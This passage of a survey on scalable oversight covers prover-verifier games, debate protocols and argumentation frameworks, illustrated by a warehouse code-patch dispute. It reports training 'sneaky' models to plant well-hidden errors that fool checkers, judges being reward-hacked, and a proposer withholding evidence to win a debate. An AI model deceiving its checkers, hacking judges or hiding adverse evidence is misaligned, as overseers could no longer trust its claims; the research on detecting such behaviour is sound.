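Over the rounds, the sneaky proposer needed more and more training to fool the checker. Larger checkers were harder to fool. A checker with a hundredth of the proposer's computing power withstood all three kinds of attack from the second round on. But a checker as large as the proposer stopped improving, perhaps because the proposer could predict its mistakes. A checker with a ten-thousandth of the proposer's computing power made the training unstable. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have solved both problems.

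The researchers also gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When they trained a proposer only to get the right final answer, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. The contractors became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model often got wrong, which is where checking matters most. When they judged solutions from the game's helpful proposer, they became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they could judge its solutions as well as the starting model's, and it solved many more problems than that model did. Training against a very small model had made the solutions clearer to people, even though no people took part in the training.

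The sneaky proposer's wrong solutions became harder for the contractors to catch, although the pilot study that found this had design flaws. By the later rounds, these solutions were mostly sound, with one well-hidden error. The method therefore trains a single model to write both clearer honest solutions and more deceptive wrong ones, depending on the prompt. In another variant, the researchers rewarded the proposer only for convincing the checker. The checker became harder to fool, but people judged the solutions no more accurately, again in a flawed pilot. A robust checker therefore doesn't guarantee arguments that are legible to people.

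The training and the human test also used different criteria. In training, a solution counted as right if its final answer was right, whereas the contractors had to judge the reasoning. A proposer could therefore earn a reward for bad reasoning that happened to end in the right number.

Training for legibility also reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee reported that the game-trained model was about 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the model trained only on right answers. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. Kirchner and colleagues thought their experiment might overstate it, because the proposer had to work out the answer and justify it in the same text. They suggested training one model to solve the problem and another to turn the first model's working into a clear proof.

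### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee tried this in February 2026 with a decoupled game. They first train a solver to get right answers, then leave it unchanged. A translator rewrites each solution for the checker and must keep the final answer. A sneaky translator sees the right answer, so that it can avoid it, and argues for a wrong one.

Their theorem concerns the version in which the checker commits first. A checker and a translator belong to an equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

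- The translator always keeps the solver's final answer.
- The checker accepts every translation whose answer is right.
- The checker rejects every solution whose answer is wrong, whoever wrote it.

The proof starts from the fact that a perfect checker would make no errors, so a checker that commits first will choose a strategy with no loss. If some wrong solution could still earn a positive score, the sneaky translator would switch to it, giving the checker a loss. If the translator changed one of the solver's answers, it could earn more by keeping the original, because the rewards always rank a matching answer above a changed one.

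The theorem doesn't show that a weak checker can reach the equilibrium, because it sets no limit on the checker's ability. A checker that could solve every problem itself would satisfy the theorem without reading the translations. The theorem also requires the translator to keep the solver's wrong answers. When the solver is wrong, the honest and sneaky translators have the same task, and only the checker can prevent a false acceptance.

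The table gives the share of right answers on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and convince | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy could hardly differ from the solver's. A translator that wrote nonsense and then copied the solver's answer would have scored just as well. The evidence that the translations were easier to check is much weaker. The sneaky translator took longer to fool the checker in the second round than in the first, and the honest translations became shorter and better organised. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people.

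The models were also small and old. The solver and translators came from Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, and the checker from Qwen2 1.5B, released in 2024. The single model may also have scored low because it had no room to reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be a main reason for the legibility tax. A fairer comparison would let it reason first.

Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's, even if the reasoning is completely different. If the solver reaches 12 through two mistakes that cancel out, the translator can write a flawless derivation of 12 and still count as faithful. This is harmless for somebody who only needs to check the 12, but it hides that the solver may fail on the next problem. The solver's own working is still available, though, and nobody has trained it to look convincing. Kirchner and colleagues saw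 this as a reason to prefer a separate translator, since training a model's working to satisfy a checker might teach the model to hide its intentions.

### Letting the checker ask questions

In all these games, the proposer sends one message and the checker decides. This limits them to NP, the class of problems where a short certificate can prove that the answer is yes, and rules out exchanges such as the earlier test with shuffled graphs. In neural interactive proofs, Hammond and Adam-Day instead train the checker to ask questions over several rounds.

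They also show that equilibria in Anil and colleagues' game may not correspond to sound proofs if the players can use a wider range of strategies. They fix this by scoring both sides on the worst case instead of the average. If a proposer can always fool the checker about one program in a thousand, the checker's average error is 0.1%, but its worst-case error is 100%. With worst-case scoring and a checker that commits first, the approximate equilibria are exactly the valid interactive proofs.

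However, ordinary training reduces the average error. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that this also limits the worst-case error if the problems are regular enough, which they aren't always. Another option is to add an adversary that searches for the claims on which the checker does worst.

In an experiment resembling the review of the warehouse patch, Hammond and Adam-Day took pairs of human-written solutions to programming challenges and had a model insert a subtle bug into one of each pair, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o argued that the code was right, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini questioned it. After training, this checker was about 11% more accurate than one trained to judge the code without GPT-4o. But the training method had made the lone checker reject too many solutions, and correcting the method made that checker much more accurate. Some of the 11% may therefore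 be due to poor training of the lone checker. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their methods do not guarantee safety, and that the game trains a powerful model partly to mislead a weaker one.

### Models that prove their own answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) keeps the checker fixed and trains only the proposer. People write the checker by hand and prove that it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most d, whatever the proposer does. The proposer then learns to give answers and convince the checker that they are right. If it fails to convince the checker at a rate of e on questions drawn from some known source, its accuracy on those questions is at least 1 − d − e.

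The proof starts from the share of answers the checker accepts, which is 1 − e. Accepted wrong answers make up at most d of all answers, so the rest of the accepted answers, at least 1 − e − d of the total, are right. If d is 1% and e is 10%, the model is right at least 89% of the time, and at most 0.01/0.9, or about 1.1%, of the accepted answers are wrong.

The high acceptance rate is important here. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the checker accepted only 135, so a third of the accepted claims could be false despite the 5% error limit.

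*Self-proving LLM (contd.)* (Zhao and Kang, 2026), notes from another lecture in the same course, describes an experiment in which a small model learned to prove that its answers to greatest common divisor problems were correct. Suppose the model outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30. It also outputs two integers, −1 and 3, for which (−1 × 84) + (3 × 30) = 6. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30 and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left side of the equation, so it must divide 6 and cannot be larger than 6. An answer of 3 would fail, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6. No wrong answer can pass, so d is 0.

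Amit and colleagues train models to prove their answers to a checker in two ways. The model can imitate records of successful proofs, or it can produce its own attempts and learn from those that the checker accepts. The second method doesn't work if the model is initially too weak to produce anything the checker accepts, so developers often begin with some imitation.

The limit d holds for every question and every proposer, while e applies only to questions from the same source. If users ask more unusual questions, completeness may fall because the model fails to prove more of its answers, but the checker's soundness error will still be at most d.

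The accuracy bound can also be far too low. GPT-5.6 Sol produced an average of 62 successful proofs on Shu and colleagues' 100 tasks, so the formula guarantees an accuracy of only about 62%, even though a model that simply asserted every claim would have been right every time.

Further tests by Shu and colleagues suggest that e can be so high because knowing how to prove something and carrying out the proof are partly separate skills, and a self-proving model needs both. GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, completed 9 of 40 multi-round proofs unaided. With practical advice, such as recording the checker's messages and leaving time for the final submission, it completed 14. A general hint about the mathematics more often led it to a broadly right approach, but it still completed only 9. When the researchers explained how each problem was built and suggested a strategy, it completed 22.

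### When the checker is also a trained model

Nobody can write an exact checker for "the patch is safe to merge", so developers may have to train a checker instead. Nobody knows how likely a trained checker is to accept a wrong answer in the worst case, and for some wrong answers the chance may be close to 100%.

Developers could estimate d by counting how often the checker accepts the proposer's wrong answers. If it rejects all 300 in a sample, they can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than about 1% of that proposer's wrong answers. But this requires knowing the right answers, in which case they could measure the proposer's accuracy directly. The estimate also doesn't apply to a different proposer, or to the same one after more training. Reinforcement learning is very good at finding the rare wrong answers that a checker accepts, and Kirchner and colleagues' attacks sometimes found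 one only after thousands of training steps.

A checker's overall accuracy is even less informative. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, correctly judged 91% of its own proofs and 89% of those by OpenAI's o3. If half the proofs were wrong and all the checker's mistakes were false acceptances, 91% accuracy would mean accepting 18% of the wrong proofs. Sedoc and colleagues' deliberation method trains neither model, so it doesn't teach the proposer to exploit its checker, but its d is also unknown.

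A trained checker is safer if it has less to decide. The warehouse proposer could learn to break its claim into statements that ordinary programs can test, such as "none of these 400 functions reads the saved total". The trained checker would then judge only whether the tested statements add up to a safe patch. That judgment would still have no proven error limit, but a person could concentrate on reviewing it.

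All these training methods also need a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones, either an answer key or a fixed checker, and unverifiable claims have neither. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many subjects with known answers might also write legibly about subjects without known answers, but they trained on only one set of problems and did not test this.

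## Whether truthful argument is the best strategy

Without an answer key, a proposer's reward can depend only on how the exchange goes. Designers of debate protocols hope that honesty makes it easier to win, so that rewarding a model for winning would produce honest arguments. Whether this works depends on what counts as honest and on the rules of the exchange.

### Three parts of honesty

Honesty in an argument has at least three parts. Sincere assertion means claiming only what your own information supports. Consistency means not contradicting yourself during the exchange. Disclosure means mentioning relevant evidence against your own position.

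Suppose the warehouse proposer knows that the monthly sales report reads saved totals and will misread a zero. If it says that no report reads saved totals, it is insincere, and if it later explains how the report uses those totals, it is also inconsistent. But it could leave out the report and say, truthfully, that a text search finds no other function that calls the patched one. It would then be sincere and consistent, and the maintainer might still merge a faulty patch.

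A protocol can directly observe consistency, but not sincerity or disclosure, because sincerity depends on what the speaker believes and disclosure on what it knows. The commitment stores show what each side has said, and questioning saved copies of a model extends the consistency check to statements it has not yet made. *Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences* (2019) describes how a listener might detect deception. The listener works out which arguments the public announcements support, then compares them with its own model of what the speaker privately thinks. In one example, a speaker announces two arguments that, according to the listener's model, the speaker does not accept. The result depends on how accurate that model is, and honest indecision can look much like deception.

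Hidden evidence is even harder to detect. If the sales report comes up later, the record shows that the proposer left it out, but not whether the proposer had the information at the time. A developer could plant a fault in some test code and see whether the model mentions it. This would give some evidence of the model's habits, but it wouldn't show what the model is leaving out of its next argument.

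### When hiding an argument pays

Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, call this kind of hiding "almost impossible to detect in practice", so they asked which rules would give nobody a reason to hide anything. Their approach comes from mechanism design, a branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a good outcome. In some auctions, for example, bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them.

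In argumentation mechanism design, each participant has a set of arguments it could make, and all participants choose simultaneously which to reveal. The mechanism pools the revealed arguments and accepts those in the grounded extension. The mechanism is strategy-proof if revealing everything is a dominant strategy for every participant. Rahwan and Larson assume that participants can hide arguments but not invent them, because an outside verifier would catch anyone who tried.

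Even then, hiding can pay. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, consider participants who each want one particular argument accepted, and give an example with four arguments in a chain. The warehouse dispute could take the same form:

| Argument | Who can make it | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1: the company has postponed the sales report's retirement | proposer | 2 |
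| 2: the company is retiring the sales report this week | a manager | 3 |
| 3: the patch breaks the sales report | checker | 4 |
| 4: the patch is safe, because the tests pass | proposer | nothing |

If everybody reveals everything, nothing attacks argument 1, so the mechanism accepts it. Argument 1 defeats argument 2, the only argument that attacks argument 3, so the mechanism accepts argument 3 too. The grounded extension is {1, 3}, and the proposer loses. If the proposer withholds the postponement, nothing attacks argument 2, which then defeats argument 3. The grounded extension becomes {2, 4}, and the proposer wins. The manager spoke in good faith from old information, and the maintainer merges a patch that breaks a report people still use.

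Rahwan and Larson's original example is similar, but there each participant wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible. One participant gets two arguments accepted by hiding another, but would get only one accepted if it disclosed them all.

When each participant wants a single argument accepted, full disclosure is the best strategy exactly when nobody can turn a loss into a win by hiding arguments, whatever the others reveal. This condition nearly restates the goal, so Rahwan and colleagues also give one that is easier to check. Full disclosure is best if none of a participant's own arguments attacks, directly or indirectly, the one it wants accepted. An indirect attack is a chain of attacks with an odd number of steps, such as the three steps from argument 1 to argument 4.

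The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the proposer could also show that the sales report skips zeros. That would defeat argument 3 regardless of the report's retirement, so the proposer would gain nothing by hiding argument 1.

If participants can also invent arguments, a second condition is needed to guarantee honesty. No argument outside a participant's own set may directly or indirectly defend the one it wants accepted, so that inventing an argument would not help. The warehouse dispute fails this condition too, because the proposer could make up argument 2 if the manager said nothing.

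These conditions are least likely to hold when the proposer has evidence that could count against its claim, which is mainly when a maintainer needs disclosure. They rule out any incentive to hide evidence when the proposer has no such evidence.

Hiding an argument also stops helping if somebody else knows it. A checker that had heard about the postponement could raise argument 1 itself. *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (2020) describes a related turn-based game in which both players know some of the arguments and others are private. It notes that privacy gives a player an advantage. This is a good reason to hold debates between models that have the same information.

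### Why debate might favour truth

The claim that debate favours truth rests on three premises:

- True positions have arguments that survive every objection, and false positions do not.
- The debaters can find those arguments, and the flaws in false ones.
- The judge recognises a surviving argument.

If all three hold, a debater arguing for the truth can always win, and a debater that can choose its side should choose the true one.

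Some true positions have no surviving argument. For example, a patch may cause no timing faults even though nobody has a record to prove it. In the earlier dispute over the concurrent path, two unchecked arguments attacked each other and both stayed undecided, although at least one had to be right. A weaker premise is that the true side usually has more arguments to choose from. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) shows how a judge can use this.

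In one example, a politician wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage coincided with higher or lower productivity. Two economists argue for opposite answers. The politician knows that one economist has 32 historical examples and the other has 8, but doesn't know which has more, and has time to check only four from each. Both can easily supply four good ones, so those examples alone can't show the politician which economist has more evidence.

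The politician can instead publish a random ranking of every possible set of four examples and promise to side with whoever submits the higher-ranked set. An economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets of four, while one with 8 can form only 70. The better-supported economist can therefore submit the higher-ranked set 99.8% of the time, even though the ranking doesn't depend on the quality of the examples.

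The politician recognises 200 historical periods from which the examples might come, so the ranking would have to cover about 65 million sets. A more serious problem is that the side with more examples is not always right. If a patch breaks one function out of 400, the proposer can truthfully cite 399 that still work, and the checker can cite only one that doesn't. A rule that rewards the longer list would nearly always pass the faulty patch. The judge could choose a different rule, but Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether any rule exists that always favours the right side is NP-complete, so there is no known method that can decide this quickly in every case.

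Obfuscated arguments challenge the premise that debaters can find the right arguments. Rohin Shah made the related point, in a discussion of debate, that the judge only has to check that each step of a breakdown follows from its parts, while the debaters have to find the whole breakdown. More capable models would be better at this, but they would also be better at finding persuasive false arguments, so it matters which skill improves faster.

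The proof that debate reaches PSPACE assumes a judge who has limited time but makes no mistakes. Real judges can be persuaded of false claims, so anyone defending debate has to explain how the exchange could correct a judge who has just been fooled.

### Defeaters of defeaters

Demski attempts such a defence in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. He starts from a conjecture by Stuart Armstrong that if an option is terrible, there is always some way to explain why to a person. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater. A model trained to produce defeaters would soon learn to argue persuasively against good options too, so he adds a second assumption, that every bad defeater has a defeater of its own. The next speaker can therefore correct a judge who falls for a bad defeater.

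He scores the debate one step at a time. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement would defeat the previous one if nobody answered it. If so, the speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. Conceding carries no penalty. The debate also has some chance of ending after each turn.

In Demski's example, somebody who has found $100 asks what to do with it:

1. One model suggests buying a kitten.
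2. The other objects that the person may have to move to a flat that bans pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office. It gains 1 point and its opponent loses 2.
3. The first model replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the office is too health-conscious for doughnuts. It gains 1 point and its opponent loses 2.
4. The second model concedes.

The uneven scores are meant to make conceding better than lying. Suppose a debater has just lost an exchange and has only a dishonest reply left. The lie will gain 1 point because the judge will believe it, but the opponent will then expose it unless the debate ends first, which has a 10% chance. If the penalty for exposure were 1 point, the debater would lose 0.9 points on average, which is less than the lie gains. With a penalty of 2 points, the average loss is 1.8, so the debater does better to concede.

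The same penalty can discourage an honest debater from refuting a lie. Suppose the honest debater gains 1 point if it convinces the judge that its opponent lied, but loses 2 points if the opponent then wins with a second lie. If the chances of these are 80% and 30%, its expected gain is 0.8 points and its expected loss is 0.6, so it should refute the first lie. If the chance of losing to a second lie were 50%, the expected loss would be 1 point, and it should leave the first lie unchallenged. By Demski's rough estimate, refuting lies is worthwhile only if telling a convincing lie is more than twice as hard as refuting one, even for the easiest lies and the hardest refutations.

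Vojtech Kovarik had argued that the scores should sum to zero, because otherwise both debaters may gain by leaving flaws alone. For example, a debater might not mention a fatal flaw that is hard to explain if a confused judge would mark both sides down. Demski accepts that this could happen in his game unless both sides are already honest. A cautious player that expects persuasive lies would concede at once to avoid the penalties. Honest players also concede quickly, because they have nothing to object to, so an observer who saw only short debates could not tell whether the models were honest or conceding to avoid penalties.

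Shah raised the deeper objection that nothing in the game distinguishes truth from falsehood if every statement, even a true one, has a convincing dishonest reply. The theory of argumentation frameworks leads to the same conclusion, since the grounded extension is empty when every argument has an attacker. Demski conceded that he had little argument left for his uneven scores. He still hoped to rely on a weaker assumption, that dishonest replies always exist but are harder for a model to find during training. The rules of the game cannot settle whether this is true, because it depends on how models learn.

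### Whether training finds the honest strategy

A winning honest strategy can exist without any model learning it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters that must learn how the judge decides from a series of verdicts. The paper gives a problem on which opposing debaters may answer half of all questions wrongly, even though each follows a strategy that is optimal by its own measure. Debaters that cooperate to learn from the judge make at most one mistake on the same problem.

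Their model is also very sensitive to bad judging. In ordinary learning of this kind, each wrong label causes roughly one extra mistake, but in debate each wrong verdict can cause several. If a problem takes up to d mistakes to learn with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can raise the number to something proportional to k × d. These are worst cases in problems built for the purpose, so they don't predict what happens with language models, but they show that it isn't enough for the honest strategy to exist.

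In *When Debate Fails* (June 2026), Guan and Hou tried to train language models on prover-estimator debate, the protocol in which an estimator gives probabilities instead of pointing to an error. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The proposer split the claim that a certain answer was right into parts, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stood in for the human judge at the end.

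Both players began as copies of the same small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. Training lasted up to 100 rounds. Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator every round to bring its probabilities closer to the judges' answers, but updated the proposer by reinforcement learning only once every five rounds. They also tried versions with three and eight billion parameters. Training the largest for 120 rounds took four days.

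Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the proposer's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the parts had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%, even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that the agents fell into degenerate strategies, either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or settling into exchanges that conveyed nothing. The results support only part of this conclusion. By their own measure, the trained proposer behaved almost exactly like the untrained one, so it cannot have learned to exploit the estimator. They also note that a frozen model would probably have done as well.

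Guan and Hou also attribute the failure to a basic mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn. However, they list small models, shallow debates and unreliable judging among the likely causes too, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. The debates contained no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so they did not test the problem the protocol was designed to solve. Guan and Hou do not consider their results a refutation of the protocol.

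Training has worked better with simpler debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026) studies models that learn from the verdicts of another model, which stays fixed. Such training often leads to reward hacking, where the learner raises its scores by pleasing the judge without giving better answers. With debate, the scores rose more slowly, the judge stayed accurate for longer, and the answers reached a higher peak accuracy. Debate closed 45% of the performance gap between a weak baseline and a strong one. A weaker judge was easier to hack, but an extra round of debate made up for this.

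The success depended on limiting the players to 150 words. The researchers think that without a limit like this, debate training would probably teach the players to hack the judge. The limit also stopped the critic from explaining complicated objections properly. A protocol that favours truth only when arguments are short is less useful for claims whose faults take several pages to explain.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, examined debate in 2026 without training any models. It used best-of-N selection, which generates many answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. This imitates the pressure of training, because generating more answers gives the proposer more chances to find one the judge will score highly. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique, which cost about $500 per question. A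 weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, was the judge.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the proposer win more often but be right less often. Showing the judge a critique as well had the opposite effect. On formal proofs in Lean, a critique also reduced the harm from selecting too heavily on the judge's score. Rebuttals raised accuracy further on the programming problems and on a set of visual puzzles, but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where giving the proposer more time to think helped more than debate did.

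Also selecting the critic's best critiques made no significant difference. Nearly all the benefit came from having an ordinary critic. This matters because the usual argument that honesty is the best strategy relies on an opponent that looks as hard as it can for flaws. Arcadia Alignment warns that its questions may have been too easy, and its selection too mild, to reveal the value of a stronger critic.

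The models also had no private space to think before writing, a restriction meant to save money. Critics often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had stopped believing them. A true objection can therefore lose because of the careless ones before it. Selection also works on one question at a time, so it cannot show whether a trained model would learn a trick that fools the judge on every question.

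All three experiments measured success mainly by the accuracy of answers or estimates, and none of the reported results measures disclosure. A proposer trained by debate might write better patches and still not disclose a fault its critic had missed. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even a correct verdict need not constrain everything else the exchange conveys.

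## From sentences to formal arguments

Dialogue protocols, argument graphs and formal proofs all start from statements with a fixed meaning. When a proposer and a checker write to each other in English, a person or a program has to turn their sentences into statements, moves and attacks before any of the theorems apply. A faithful translation includes both what the speaker said and the premises the speaker left unstated. If the translation is unfaithful, the verdict can be wrong even if every later step is correct.

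### Where a translation can go wrong

*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that builds an argument graph from a text by asking a language model a series of narrow questions. In a dialogue, somebody must also decide what kind of move each sentence makes. The table lists five such decisions and, for each, an error that could occur in the warehouse dispute.

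| Step | What somebody wrote | Mistaken translation | Guarantee that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the text into statements | "An empty order no longer crashes, and nothing else depends on the old behaviour." | one statement instead of two | the checker can concede one premise and challenge the other |
| Classifying moves | "OK, so the patch is safe. And the sales report?" | a concession that the patch is safe | the store holds only what the checker granted |
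| Matching sentences | "No report reads saved totals." Later: "The monthly summary averages stored order values." | two unrelated statements | the consistency rule catches contradictions |
| Supplying unstated premises | "No other function calls this one, so nothing else depends on it." | a step that allows no exceptions | the checker can attack every doubtful step |
| Finding attacks and supports | "The tests miss the concurrent path." Reply: "The patch leaves that path alone." | no attack | a well-defended claim wins |

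Errors in dividing the text affect all the later steps. Pirozelli and colleagues tested their program on 42 short arguments from a textbook. It found 73% of the statements the textbook's author had marked and identified the main conclusion 92.5% of the time. Some mismatches were harmless because the program had only kept two clauses together that the author had split.

On a set of student essays, the program scored 22.9 out of 100 for linking the right statements when it was given the annotators' statements, but only 0.4 when it had to find the statements itself. A statement counted as found only if its boundaries exactly matched the annotators'. This rule exaggerates the drop, but a link can't be right if the statement at either end is wrong.

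Misclassifying a move can do even more harm. Under Prakken's protocol, a claim counts as "in" as soon as the other side concedes it, even if objections remain open. A classifier that mistakes the checker's "OK" for a concession therefore immediately puts the proposer ahead. Under Mackenzie's rule that silence implies consent, missing a challenge has much the same effect as recording a concession. The PERSUASIO platform uses a language model to classify moves, so the accuracy of its commitment stores depends on how accurately the model classifies them.

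### A word with two meanings

A commitment store can look consistent even though a word in it has changed its meaning. Suppose the warehouse dispute goes like this:

1. The proposer claims that the patch is safe. When the checker asks what this means, it answers that an empty order no longer crashes the program.
2. The checker submits an empty order, sees it go through and concedes that the patch is safe.
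3. The proposer says that the maintainer merges every safe patch. The checker concedes this too, because the company's rules say so. In those rules, a safe patch is one that breaks nothing.
4. The proposer concludes that the maintainer should merge the patch.

Both concessions are true as the checker meant them, and the conclusion follows from the sentences in the store. Neither Prakken's consistency rule nor Mackenzie's resolve move applies, because there is no contradiction. The error, known as equivocation, shows up only if the store has separate entries for the two meanings of "safe". Questioning a saved copy of the proposer, as in the cross-examination described earlier, can expose the shift in meaning, but only if the checker asks about the word.

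Programs often match sentences by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how close the lists are. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to merge similar arguments that different language models have written about the same claim. The method suits that purpose, but it would not catch the equivocation above. "The patch is safe" has the same wording in both senses, so no similarity threshold can separate them unless the comparison includes the surrounding text.

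### Premises nobody stated

The proposer's argument from the text search depends on an unstated premise, that everything relying on the old behaviour calls the patched function. This premise is false because the sales report relies on the old behaviour without calling the function.

If the translator adds the missing premise to the graph, the checker can attack that premise. If the translator treats the step as a defeasible rule, which allows exceptions, the checker can still undercut it. But if the translator treats the step as a strict rule, nobody can attack it, even though it is the proposer's weakest point.

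Adding the premise has a drawback too, because it commits the proposer to a sentence it never wrote, in wording the translator chose. A charitable translator might write "almost everything that depends on the behaviour calls the function", which may well be true and is harder to refute. Two annotators rated the adequacy of the premises that Pirozelli and colleagues' program supplied, giving an average of 2.86 on a scale from 1 to 3, but they could not ask whether the original speakers would have accepted those premises.

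### One missed attack

The earlier dispute over the concurrent path began with three arguments: the patch is safe because the tests pass (A), the tests miss the concurrent path (B), and the patch doesn't change that path (C). B attacks A, and C attacks B. C defeats B only by making the gap in the tests irrelevant, so the premises of both can be true, and a program that looks for contradictions can easily miss C's attack.

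| | Both attacks recorded | C's attack on B missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments that nothing attacks | {C} | {B, C} |
| Grounded extension | {A, C} | {B, C} |
| Verdict on A | accepted | rejected |

The calculation is correct in both columns. In the second, the proposer also loses the grounded game, because the rules no longer allow C as a reply to B. The translation has therefore made the system incomplete, since a well-defended claim now fails.

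A missed attack can also undermine soundness. Suppose the checker adds D, the argument about the shared helper, and the maintainer ranks it above C, so that the patch should fail. If the translator misses D's attack, the grounded extension becomes {A, C, D}. The maintainer then accepts the patch based on a set that contains two contradictory statements and counts as conflict-free only because the translator didn't record the conflict.

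The accuracy of individual links is a poor guide to the accuracy of verdicts, because some missed attacks don't change the verdict. In the three-argument dispute, A is accepted even if the translator misses B's attack on it. Suppose the translator finds each of the two attacks 80% of the time, independently of the other. A is then accepted 84% of the time: 80% because the translator finds C's attack on B, and another 4% because it misses both attacks.

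### Arguments with numerical strengths

Some systems give each argument a degree of strength instead of accepting or rejecting it. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, introduced this approach for language models under the name ArgLLMs. A model writes one argument for a claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those. The same model gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, and a fixed formula called DF-QuAD calculates the strength of the claim:

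1. Combine the strengths of the attacking arguments, v₁ to vₙ, into a = 1 − (1 − v₁) × … × (1 − vₙ). Combine the supporting arguments into s in the same way. A side with no arguments gets 0.
2. Let b be the claim's own base score. If s is at least a, the claim's strength is b + (1 − b) × (s − a). Otherwise it is b − b × (a − s).

A claim counts as true if its strength is above 0.5. In one example, the claim is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument scores 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70. With a neutral base score of 0.5, the claim's strength would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15, or 0.575. Freedman and colleagues report 0.75, which implies that the model initially gave the claim a base score of about 0.71 and that the arguments added only about 0.04.

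OpenAI's GPT-4o judged 85% of 500 medical claims correctly when asked directly. As an ArgLLM, it was right 80 to 83% of the time when it chose the claim's base score, and 74 to 76% when that score was neutral. With smaller models, ArgLLMs that chose the base score did about as well as ordinary step-by-step prompting.

The main advantage of ArgLLMs is that a user can contest the result. Freedman and colleagues prove that lowering the score of an argument against the claim never weakens the claim. In one case, they corrected a wrong verdict by lowering the score of a fallacious attacking argument from 0.9 to 0.5. The verdict follows exactly from the arguments and their scores, but the method has no independent check on the scores.

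The formula also gives repeated arguments extra weight. One supporting argument with a strength of 0.5 gives a combined support of 0.5, but three paraphrases of it give 0.875. A proposer that rewords its arguments therefore gains from every duplicate the translator fails to merge. Carneades is less vulnerable to this because it counts only the strongest argument on each side.

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) reports a November 2026 test of several such methods on 2,186 questions about the outcomes of debates, such as which side won over more of the audience. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 74.4% of the time when asked directly, but only about 65% when used as an ArgLLM.

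Han and colleagues' own method, Qnt-Arg, reached 78.4% accuracy. It builds arguments from what each speaker said and scores each argument separately from its link to the claim. The claim's base score comes from another model, designed to return probabilities. That model alone was right 77.0% of the time, and Qnt-Arg fell to 74.8% with a neutral base score. The argument graph therefore contributed fairly little. The questions were also about who won, and the winner may not have had the better case.

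One of their examples resembles the missed attack in the patch dispute. In a debate on performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the claim was that the side in favour would gain more support. Two rebuttals weakened arguments against this claim, and the claim ended with a strength of 0.526 and a correct verdict of "true". When the researchers set the weight of those two attacks to zero, the strength fell to 0.492 and the verdict flipped.

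For fact-checking, Han and colleagues used the grounded extension instead. If two sources contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other, but if their credibility scores are equal, neither attacks. The grounded extension can therefore contain two equally credible sources that contradict each other. With up to ten sources per question, the extension contained every source for 73 to 94% of questions, depending on the dataset. In those cases it did not help the model choose between them.

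### Graphs that models build and review

Carneades needs more detailed graphs, with types of premise, proof standards and argumentation schemes. In *CAF-Gen* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026), one copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro added these details to 402 student essays and another copy reviewed the results. People had already marked the statements and links in the essays, so much of the translation was already done. The reviewer accepted 34.6% of the graphs on the first attempt and 91.3% within five attempts.

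The rise in acceptance shows only that two copies of the same model came to agree. The accepted graphs kept 99.1% of the links that people had marked, but about a third of their links were new. Bąba and Chudziak regard the new links as connections implicit in the text, and they approved of the changes in eight of the ten essays they examined by hand. However, any new link may represent an argument the essay's writer never made, which is a problem when the graph is used for checking.

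Merging can also change what a writer said. In one essay, the system merged the claim that saving some of your earnings is essential with the claim that people have no choice but to save for some time. It kept only the first. Bąba and Chudziak see no loss of information in this, but the remaining claim omits the time limit.

There were no reference answers for the premise types or proof standards, so nobody knows how many were right. The choice of proof standard can decide the verdict, as in the earlier example with numerical weights. That choice reflects how much risk somebody is willing to take, which a model cannot infer from the text of an argument.

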